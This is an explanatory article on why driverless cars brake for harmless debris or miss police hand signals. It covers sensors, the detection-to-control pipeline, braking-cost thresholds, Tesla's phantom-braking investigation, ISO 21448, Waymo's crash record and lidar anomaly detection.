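# Perception failures in autonomous driving: harmless objects and police hand signals

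## How a driverless car turns sensor data into a decision

A driverless car scans its surroundings many times a second with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Software turns the measurements into a description of the objects, people and road nearby, a step engineers call perception. It then forecasts how things will move and chooses a path and a speed. People commonly call it a perception failure when a car brakes for something harmless or drives past something that should have stopped it, but the mistake is often in a later step.

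Suppose a plastic bag blows across a freeway in front of a driverless car. The car should stay in its lane and keep roughly the same speed, because the bag can't do any damage, while braking hard risks a rear-end collision and swerving would take the car into the next lane. Now suppose the car approaches a green light, and a police officer in the intersection raises a palm towards it. The car must stop before the intersection and wait until the officer waves it on. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), a paper on recognising Chinese police gestures, notes that hand signals from traffic police can override lights and signs. The officer's order still applies if a passing truck hides the officer for a few seconds.

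MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* already described both problems in 2014. In it, Chris Urmson, who then directed the Google project that became Waymo, said the car's sensors could not distinguish a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, so the car would try to drive around either. The car registered pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, and Urmson agreed that it would miss an officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. Some commercial robotaxis now respond to police gestures, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites.

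### What the sensors measure

A camera records colour and texture in fine detail, so the car depends on it for traffic lights, signs, a uniform and the position of a hand. Cameras are poor at measuring distance and speed, and they do worse at night and in bad weather, according to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the object lies at distance d = ct/2; an echo from 100 metres away returns after about 0.67 microseconds. Pulses in many directions build up a cloud of 3D points, and Waymo (2021) reported that its lidar had a range of up to 300 metres in any light. The points carry no colour, so a lidar cannot distinguish a red signal from a green one (MIT Technology Review, *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types*).

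Radar uses radio waves, reaches 250 metres or more, and measures radial velocity directly through the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of an echo from a moving object (*CLOCs-R*, 2026). Radial velocity is only the part of the motion along the line from sensor to object. For an object moving at speed v, at an angle θ to that line, it equals v cos θ, so a bag blowing straight across the lane contributes almost nothing. The strength of the echo depends on the material. Metal reflects strongly and wood is virtually transparent, according to *AD$^2$* (2026), and pedestrians return weak echoes. A crushed drinks can may therefore stand out better on radar than a person does. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates radar's performance as high in rain and fog, cameras' as poor in both, and lidar's as medium in rain and poor in fog.

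Most driverless cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo (2026) introduced a sixth-generation system that combines 17-megapixel cameras with lidar, imaging radar and microphones that pick up sirens. Software can combine the raw data, combine features extracted from each sensor's data, or interpret each sensor's data separately and then combine the results. Wei and colleagues write the last method as Z = G(z₁, …, zₘ), where each z is one sensor's output and G is the rule that merges them. If the object is a bag, the camera's output might be "bag" and the lidar's "object, 40 centimetres high", while the radar detects nothing. G has to merge these into a single result. Combining sensors often helps. Waymo explains that when a camera picks up a stop sign, lidar can reveal that the sign is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus.

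No sensor in the set measures mass, stiffness or intent. A bag full of air and a bag full of rubble can have the same outline. *Nudge Before You Push* (2026) addresses this problem for patrol robots, which encounter boxes that look alike but hold different loads. Its robot presses a fingertip against the box and estimates the mass from the resistance. A car at freeway speed can't do this, so it must estimate mass and stiffness from appearance and movement. It must also infer intent. The sensors supply the position of an arm, and software has to work out from the arm, the clothing and the place that someone is giving an order. In a pilot test, *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) found that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, did not yet interpret moving traffic gestures reliably enough for safety-critical use.

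### From detection to braking

The classical design processes data in stages. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) list the main stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and perception consists of detection, classification and tracking. An error at any of these points can cause the car to mishandle a harmless object or a police officer's hand signal.

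Detection determines whether an object is present and where it is. A thin bag may return a handful of lidar points in one scan and none in the next. Missing the bag is harmless, but when the car detects it again, the bag can look like an obstacle that has just appeared at short range. Missing the officer is far more serious, because the car then follows the green light and drives on. This can happen when a van in the next lane hides the officer completely, or when the detector merges the officer with a group of people on the crossing.

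Next, a classifier gives the object a label from a fixed list. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a neural network computes a probability for each class and then selects one. If the list has no entry for plastic bags, the classifier labels the bag as something else, perhaps an animal. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from autonomous vehicles, uses the term "aliasing" for one object that seems like another. The label "pedestrian" is correct for the officer but can be of little use, because it leaves out the uniform and the raised palm. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that object detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label.

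Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that each object keeps one identity and one history. It also estimates speed from the change in position. If the estimated centre of a tumbling bag jumps by 30 centimetres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the speed estimate will be off by 3 metres per second, about twice walking pace, unless the tracker smooths out the jump. If a passing truck hides the officer, the tracker may treat the officer as a new object when they reappear, with no history and so no record of the order to stop. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer whose directions it had followed.

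A prediction module then forecasts where everything will be over the next several seconds. A model trained on how animals and pedestrians move will predict the path of a windblown bag poorly, and may place the bag in the car's lane when it is about to lift over the roof. At the intersection, it is easy to predict that the officer will stand still, but the car needs an accurate forecast of the cross traffic. A model that relies on the traffic lights will predict that those drivers will wait at their red light, even though the officer is waving them through.

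The planner uses this information to choose a trajectory, weighing the risk of collision against traffic rules, progress and comfort. It acts on a possible hazard once the probability exceeds a threshold. Even if the bag is correctly labelled, a planner that treats every object in the lane as equally solid will brake or swerve. Objects beside the lane can have the same effect. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, warned that a box, bicycle or traffic cone at the roadside may be enough to make a driverless car stop dangerously in the street or on a freeway off-ramp. In the officer's case, the planner may give the green light priority over the raised palm, or treat the officer as an obstacle to steer around. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes a similar incident on a California freeway in 2026, when a Waymo car tried to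 get around a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding traffic back. The Waymo car had presumably detected the patrol car but failed to recognise what it was doing.

Last, the control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. It can brake for the bag more sharply than the plan required. It can also carry out a correct decision about the officer too late and leave the car stopped in the middle of the intersection.

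Many "perception failures" are errors of judgement that follow a correct detection, and official documents do not always distinguish them from failures to detect. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, lists the causes as the software failing to recognise the zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

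Errors of judgement may cause more accidents than errors of detection. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) treats the two separately. In two of its experiments, the driving policy, meaning the software that chooses the manoeuvre plus its safety monitors, fails in one hazard out of 1,000 when perception has failed. When perception has worked, the policy fails in one out of 100,000 or one out of a million. If perception fails in one hazard out of 1,000, accidents that begin with a perception failure occur at a rate of 0.001 × 0.001, or one per million hazards. Accidents after a correct detection are ten times as common if the policy fails in one out of 100,000, and about as common if it fails in one out of a million. The study concludes that the policy's failure rate dominates, but its inputs are assumptions. If perception failed in one hazard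 out of ten, accidents that begin with a perception failure would be more common at either rate.

The system described so far is modular, with separate programs that each pass their results to the next. They pass on limited information, typically position, velocity, acceleration and distance according to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), and errors accumulate from one module to the next. The planner may never receive details such as the crinkled surface of the bag or the angle of the officer's wrist. An end-to-end system learns the whole task together, from sensor data to a path or to steering and acceleration, so any detail in the image can in principle affect the braking. However, engineers find it hard to trace a bad decision to its source in such a system. In practice, the two designs now overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many current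 end-to-end systems still build internal representations of objects and occupied space, and the two-part model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* also combines elements of both designs.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when the system reports a hazard or an order that is not there; it is a false alarm. A false negative occurs when the system misses a hazard or an order that is there. For something that looks like a bag on the freeway, the possibilities are these:

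| | System reports a hazard | System reports no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The object is solid | True positive: the car brakes or changes lane | False negative: the car hits it |
| The object is an empty bag | False positive: the car brakes or swerves for nothing | True negative: the car drives on |

And for a person with a raised hand at a green light:

| | System reports an order to stop | System reports no order |
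|---|---|---|
| An officer is stopping the car | True positive: the car stops and waits | False negative: the car enters the intersection |
| A pedestrian is greeting a friend | False positive: the car stops at a green light | True negative: the car proceeds with normal care |

*Mutual Benefit* defines a false positive as an object that the system perceives where there is none. By that definition, a car that detects the bag and slams on its brakes has made no detection error. Its response counts as a false positive only if one counts hazards rather than objects. In the officer's table, the classification can change over time because an order lasts. A car that stops correctly and then sets off while the order still stands goes from a true positive to a false negative within seconds.

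Researchers summarise such tables with two ratios. Precision is the share of reported hazards that are real, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the share of real hazards that the system reports, TP/(TP + FN). If a car meets 10 solid objects and 1,000 empty bags, and brakes for all 10 objects and 40 of the bags, its recall is 100% and its precision is 10/50, or 20%. Four out of five times it brakes, it is a false alarm, even though the car ignored 96% of the bags.

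### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

Evidence about these errors comes from vehicles with driver assistance and vehicles with automated driving systems. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary, with six levels from 0 to 5. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), builds on these levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2, where the system steers, controls speed, or does both, and a human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, is hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task, usually within set limits such as certain roads or weather. A person must be ready to take over on request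 at Level 3, but not at Level 4, where driverless taxis operate.

A system's category therefore can't be judged by how much of the driving it does. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle a whole city trip, but it counts as driver assistance because the driver has to watch the road and intervene. A driver who neglects that duty is still the driver under SAE International's definitions. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment, but it too can brake for a bag.

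Crash records are less likely to capture perception errors by driver assistance than by automated driving systems. With driver assistance, an attentive driver may notice a police officer the system missed and prevent a crash, so the error never appears in the crash reports. NHTSA also requires fewer reports for driver assistance. Its order covers crashes to which a vehicle contributed by braking, even if it hit nothing itself, but companies must report a crash involving a Level 2 system only if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed or property damage is expected to exceed $1,000. If a car brakes for a plastic bag and the driver behind causes $2,000 of damage to its bumper, the crash enters the federal data if an automated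 driving system was in control, but usually doesn't if the system was driver assistance.

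## What false alarms and missed hazards cost

Where the planner's threshold for braking should lie depends on what each mistake would cost.

### When braking is worth it

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that the object is solid or that the person is ordering the car to stop. Let F be the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of a miss, in any common unit, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the car brakes, it pays F only when there was no danger, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it drives on, it pays M only when the danger was real, so the expected cost is pM. Braking is the cheaper choice when

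pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of M to F. Setting it requires deciding how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one miss, but not putting a price on an injury.

At a green light in slow traffic, a needless stop delays a few people for a few seconds, so F might be 1. Missing an officer's order to stop could send the car into cross traffic or into the officer, so M might be 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the car should stop even if there is only a one in 500 chance that the person is giving an order. On a freeway with a truck close behind, braking hard for light debris could cause a rear-end crash, so F might be 20. Hitting the debris would probably only damage the car, so M might be 100. The threshold is then 20/120, or about 0.17. These values are only illustrative, but the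 thresholds differ by a factor of more than 150.

No single threshold works for both scenes. With a threshold of 0.001, a car on the freeway would brake for an object with a 2% chance of being harmful. The expected cost of braking would be 0.98 × 20 = 19.6, compared with 0.02 × 100 = 2 for driving on. With a threshold of 0.17, a car at the intersection would drive on despite a 10% chance that an officer was stopping it, at an expected cost of 100, compared with 0.9 for stopping. A compromise of 0.01 doesn't help much. The car would still brake for the 2% object on the freeway, and at the intersection it would drive on despite a 0.5% chance that an officer was stopping it, even though the expected cost of driving on would be five times that of stopping.

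The harms can also change within a scene. If the truck drops back and F falls from 20 to 1, the threshold for the same debris falls to about 0.01, and the car should brake for an object it was right to drive over a few seconds earlier. The planner therefore needs data on the traffic behind as well as the object ahead.

The rule allows only two actions, but a real car can also slow down gently, which does less harm than a hard stop and gives it time for another look. The rule also assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If braking would only make a collision less severe, M should include only the harm that braking avoids. Finally, the rule needs an accurate p, which is difficult at very low thresholds. If a neural network estimates the chance of an order at 0.0005 when the true figure is 0.005, the error looks tiny but is enough to make the car drive on when it should stop.

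For a company, M can include the loss of the whole business. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), names two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes: the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Needless stops rarely have such consequences, although a car that stops in the wrong place can also cause a serious crash.

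### Why most alarms can be false

The rarer real danger is, the lower a detector's precision. Suppose that a car meets 100,000 objects that might be dangerous, and that 1 in 1,000 of them is. The detector catches 99% of the dangerous objects and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 99 of the 100 dangerous objects, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

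P(danger | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

Reducing false alarms to one harmless object in 1,000 would be a tenfold improvement, and half the alarms would still be wrong.

Whether a 9% chance of danger justifies braking depends on the scene. The car should brake at the intersection, where the threshold is 0.1%, but not on the freeway, where it is 17%. On the freeway the car needs more evidence. A second alarm from an independent detector with the same error rates would raise the probability of danger from 9% to about 91%. Two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart aren't independent, because whatever made the bag look solid in the first frame is probably still there in the second. A camera and a lidar are closer to being independent, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

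Base rates also vary by place. Very few people near an ordinary street are directing traffic, but someone standing in the middle of a busy intersection where the signals have failed may well be. If 1 in 10 such people is directing traffic, about 92% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A car that takes account of dead signals or a parked police car can therefore rely much more on the same gesture detector.

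### Phantom braking in Teslas

NHTSA spent more than four years investigating freeway false alarms that drivers call phantom braking, in which the car brakes suddenly with no real hazard ahead. The investigation, PE22002, covered driver assistance in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. When it opened the case on 16 February 2022, NHTSA (2022) estimated that 416,000 vehicles were involved and counted 354 complaints from the previous nine months. The closing document, NHTSA (2026), raises the number of vehicles to 695,000 and gives a lower count of 314 complaints at the opening.

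By the time the case closed on 29 June 2026, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints, which NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, and the combined total without duplicates was 25,900. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla had a record of any crash, injury or death. In a typical incident, a car was travelling at highway speed with cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature engaged. It slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

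Following distance helps explain why nobody crashed. If a car slows by 15 mph over two seconds, a vehicle behind it that holds its speed gains about 7 metres, and then another 7 metres every second. At 65 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has an ample gap of about 58 metres. A tailgater half a second behind has less than 15 metres and must react within about three seconds. NHTSA concluded that the slowdowns had not closed the gap to following vehicles enough to cause a collision.

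NHTSA did not name a cause. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road, and some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. A shadow can look like an object to a camera but returns no radar echo, so removing radar may have made such false alarms more common.

Complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 about six weeks later, then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and they may well have worked. But complaints are a poor measure of how often the problem occurs. NHTSA noticed that they rose around public events, including a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Drivers may also have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it.

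NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla, because complaints had dwindled and the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. The investigation suggests that F is usually small for a brief slowdown in a car with an attentive driver. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, which have nobody on board to press the accelerator.

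### How many encounters it takes

The risk of a crash could still be above zero even though none occurred in 25,900 incidents. If each encounter has an independent probability q of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives qn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n encounters without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the Tesla incidents were a fair sample of all such slowdowns, the chance of a crash in each slowdown would be below about 1 in 8,600.

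Under this rule, a car that obeys 300 police officers in a row could still be disobeying 1 in 100. Showing that it disobeys fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a mistake, or about 47,000 with one mistake. If a car met an officer directing traffic once every 10,000 miles, which is only a guess, 30,000 encounters would take 300 million miles. That is more than the 271.3 million miles Waymo says its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

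The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but every software update can change it. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after major updates. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, replied that every major update goes through rigorous testing, including simulation. Companies can stage encounters with officers on a test track or in simulation to reach a large n quickly. But those encounters count towards the bound only if they resemble the ones on the road, and encounters in which an officer stands somewhere unexpected or uses an unusual gesture are the hardest to include.

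Deaths are also too few for a reliable comparison. Zipper reports that American drivers travel about 80 million miles for every death. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher death rate per mile than the average driver's. But with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one death per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so the true rate could be several times worse or several times better than the human average. Raifman and Koopman both accept that Waymo has not driven far enough to show which is true, and Koopman estimates that it would need around 2 billion miles.

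### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448, released in June 2022, is a safety standard for errors that occur when nothing is broken. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and covers cases such as a car that brakes for a bag because its classifier can't recognise one, even though its sensors and computers work as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed brake controller. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires safety auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023).

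Under the standard, the manufacturer first specifies the system and lists the ways its behaviour could be hazardous. It then sets an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk it will treat as reasonable. Next it searches for weaknesses in the design and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose them. For a missed order to stop, a triggering condition might be a truck that hides the officer or a rain cape over the uniform. The manufacturer fixes what it can, tests the system in known hazardous scenarios, and looks for unknown ones through road driving and long-term fleet tests. After release, it has to keep monitoring the risk.

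*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's own example, a false alarm in automatic emergency braking. Needless braking can cause a harmful rear-end collision that the people involved can't be counted on to control, so the manufacturer can't dismiss the risk. Under the example's criterion, the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The manufacturer calculates the average distance between those collisions by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and can then add a safety factor.

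Teoh and colleagues found that on surface streets in the cities they studied, human drivers rear-ended another vehicle in two-vehicle crashes about 0.43 times per million miles, or once every 2.3 million miles. Like the standard, Betschinske and colleagues treat needless braking as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate, so the 3/n rule applies. With that human crash rate as the limit, the manufacturer would need about 7 million test miles without a needless emergency stop, or 14 million with a safety factor of two. Betschinske and colleagues note that the criterion is strict in one respect, because it treats every needless stop as a collision. Under it, each of Tesla's 25,900 incidents would have counted as a crash.

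Driving seven million miles is expensive but possible. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the same calculation for driverless systems gives an impractical distance. They compared ways to reduce it and found none that could replace road testing entirely. To judge how often a car misses a police officer, the manufacturer would also need a benchmark. The rate at which human drivers disobey an officer's signal would be a natural choice, but crash statistics don't provide it because most disobeyed signals don't end in a collision.

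Putze and colleagues object that the standard's basic terms are too vague for this kind of calculation. It never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" depend on that term. They suggest defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, including omissions such as failing to slow down. Driving on past an officer would count. They also point out that the standard limits harm to injuries and damage to people's health, which excludes a rear-end crash that only dents a bumper. The standard judges a risk partly by whether people can control it. The Tesla drivers could do so by pressing the accelerator, but in a driverless car that task largely falls to the system. Putze and colleagues propose that the standard should take this into account.

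### Waymo's crash record

If rare errors are so hard to count directly, a company's overall crash record might seem the next best evidence. Waymo's is the longest available in the United States, and it is very good. Over its 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark comes from police records and leaves out freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The improvement varies a great deal by type of crash:

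| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from outside the company, although they relied on Waymo's mileage data. They read the reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024, kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

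Needless braking should show up in the front-to-rear row, where Waymo's advantage is smallest. Such crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about one in six at the human rate, but this larger share can be explained without needless braking. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do. Since every two-vehicle rear-end crash involves one driver who hits and one who is hit, the total would fall by a little under half if other drivers went on hitting Waymo's cars from behind at the ordinary human rate. That is close to what happened. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but this rests on only 13 crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. There is therefore no sign that needless braking causes rear-end crashes on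 a large scale, though a smaller effect could easily go undetected in this data.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares types of crash across all US operators of automated driving systems, a method that requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang recognises that abrupt braking could distort this result, because a car that brakes for every bag gets hit more often, which makes its ratio look better. To check for this, Jang looked at how often cars hit from behind were stationary. Automated cars were stationary in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human drivers, and Jang takes this as a sign that abrupt braking did not distort the ratio. The test is weak because a car that brakes suddenly for a bag is often still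 moving when the driver behind hits it, so phantom braking would also produce a low share of stationary cars.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymo cars and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in half of those the Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Two crashes may have followed phantom braking. In one, Waymo attributed the stop to the "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", but there may have been no such vehicle. This suggests phantom braking plays a part in a small share of serious crashes, perhaps 2 or 3%. But Waymo writes the reports, and in the other case it did not explain why the car had stopped.

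The crash record is much less informative about missed officers and harmless debris. A car that ignores an officer usually hits nothing, so no crash enters the data. Suppose Waymo's cars had ignored 100 more orders to stop and two of those incidents had injured someone. The total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 184, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still have been 82%. Crash counts also leave out some incidents involving debris. Teoh and colleagues removed 76 incidents that they did not consider crashes, such as a car running over small debris. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its own car. If a Waymo car brakes for a bag and the two vehicles behind it collide with each other, Waymo's comparison does not include the crash.

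Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it was unfair to compare Waymo with human drivers because its cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark largely avoids this problem because it also excludes human driving on freeways. But this means the comparison provides no evidence about how the cars respond to a bag on the freeway, where a needless stop does the most harm.

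Other objections concern empty vehicles and remote assistance. Koopman estimated that robotaxis should cause only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis, simply because they carry fewer people and spend about half their time empty. Jang found that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Waymo answers that crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have also fallen by 82%. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants companies to disclose how much help the cars get from remote staff. That matters particularly for police encounters, because a good record could partly reflect the judgement of those staff.

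Koopman has also said that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Zipper's examples of such cases include Waymo cars that drove into floodwater and one that drove through an active crime scene where police had drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the question is how often robotaxis make such mistakes compared with how often people make dangerous ones. That is the right question for overall safety, and Waymo's injury figures provide much of the answer. Answering it for police officers would require knowing how many officers the cars had met and how many they had disobeyed, but Waymo's published data files cover miles and crashes, not encounters with officers.

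## Detecting objects the car was never trained on

A threshold for braking is useful only if the car has detected the object. Debris is hard to detect because almost anything can fall off a truck, and no training set covers everything. Between 2011 and 2014, road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes in the United States each year, with 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures that Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) cite in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. Those figures are more than a decade old and describe human drivers, who can recognise objects such as a mattress.

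### Why a fixed list of classes fails

For every pixel or lidar point, a classifier computes a score z for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier can't answer "none of these". SemanticKITTI, a widely used lidar training set, has 19 classes, including road, car, person and vegetation. None of them fits a mattress, so any label it gets will be wrong.

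Some wrong labels are much more dangerous than others. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier labelled an armchair on the road as "road", so the planner would treat the way as clear. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair that a network confidently labelled "other-vehicle". A car would probably brake for that chair, although its prediction module might forecast that the chair would drive away. A strip of tyre is more likely to be labelled "road" than "other-vehicle", because it is dark, nearly flat and surrounded by asphalt.

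One way to detect unfamiliar objects is to add a class for everything else and train it on the objects that human labellers left out of the main list. Li and colleagues point out that these are mostly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Training on them teaches the network to recognise street furniture, which does little to help it detect other objects, such as a mattress.

### Looking for anything that stands above the road

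Geometric detection finds obstacles without classifying them. The software estimates the road surface from lidar points or a pair of cameras, removes the points that lie on it, and groups the rest into clusters. It treats any cluster that is tall enough as an obstacle. This works well for a mattress at 20 metres, but much less well for a low object far away.

Suppose a lidar's rows of laser beams are 0.1 degrees apart. At 100 metres, the gap between rows is 100 × tan(0.1°), or about 17.5 cm, so at most one row can hit an object 15 cm tall. If the object's position relative to the rows is random, the probability of a hit is 15/17.5, or about 86%. Otherwise the object returns no points. Even when a row does hit, if the points within it are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 35 cm apart at that distance, and an object 60 cm wide returns only one or two of them.

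Many lidars have wider gaps. The one Nekrasov and colleagues used has 128 rows spread over 45 degrees, or about 0.35 degrees between rows if they are evenly spaced. At 50 metres the gap is 31 cm, so a 15 cm object there has about an even chance of returning a signal in a given scan. The rows shift as the car moves, so the lidar may detect an object in one scan that it missed in the scan before.

The software can also misjudge the road surface. If its estimate of the slope is off by 0.1 degrees, its estimate of the road's height is off by 17 cm at 100 metres, which is more than the height of the object. The software may then remove the object along with the road or report bare asphalt as an obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues saw both errors when they tried a ground-removal program called Patchwork++. It worked at short range but performed worse at longer range and on uneven roads, and they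 found it very hard to tune for different terrain.

### Looking for anything unfamiliar

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel or point a score for how little it resembles the classes the network knows. The simplest score uses the probabilities the classifier has already computed. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, use it as the starting point for their own detector:

A = 1 − max p_k.

A is close to 0 when the network gives one label nearly all the probability, and higher when the probability is spread over several labels. For example, a network with four classes (road, car, person and vegetation) might give a patch of mattress scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 1.65 and 2.72, which add up to 16.24. "Road" is the most probable label at 7.39/16.24, or 45.5%, so A is 0.545. The table compares the mattress with ordinary road and with a strip of tyre that the network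 mislabels as road.

| Patch | Scores for the four classes | Highest probability | A | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 99.6% | 0.004 | −8.0 |
| Mattress | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 45.5% | 0.545 | −2.8 |
| Strip of tyre | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | −6.0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the car flags the mattress but misses the tyre, because A can't detect the network's confident errors. The last column shows the energy, −ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)), which is higher for unfamiliar objects. Softmax only compares the classes with each other, but energy also reflects how strongly the patch matches any of them. The tyre matches road better than any other class, but less strongly than real road does, so an energy threshold of −7 would catch it.

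In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tried five such formulas, including energy, on several lidar networks and found that none was best on all of them.

Newer methods change the network as well as the formula. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) trains a network to give points of the same class similar internal features. The method stores the average features of each class and gives a high anomaly score to any point whose features are far from every average. Li and colleagues go further by creating artificial anomalies. They raise part of a patch of road in a lidar scan into a smooth random bump and train the network to treat the bump as unknown. The variety of shapes stops the network from memorising particular objects, even though no bump looks much like a mattress.

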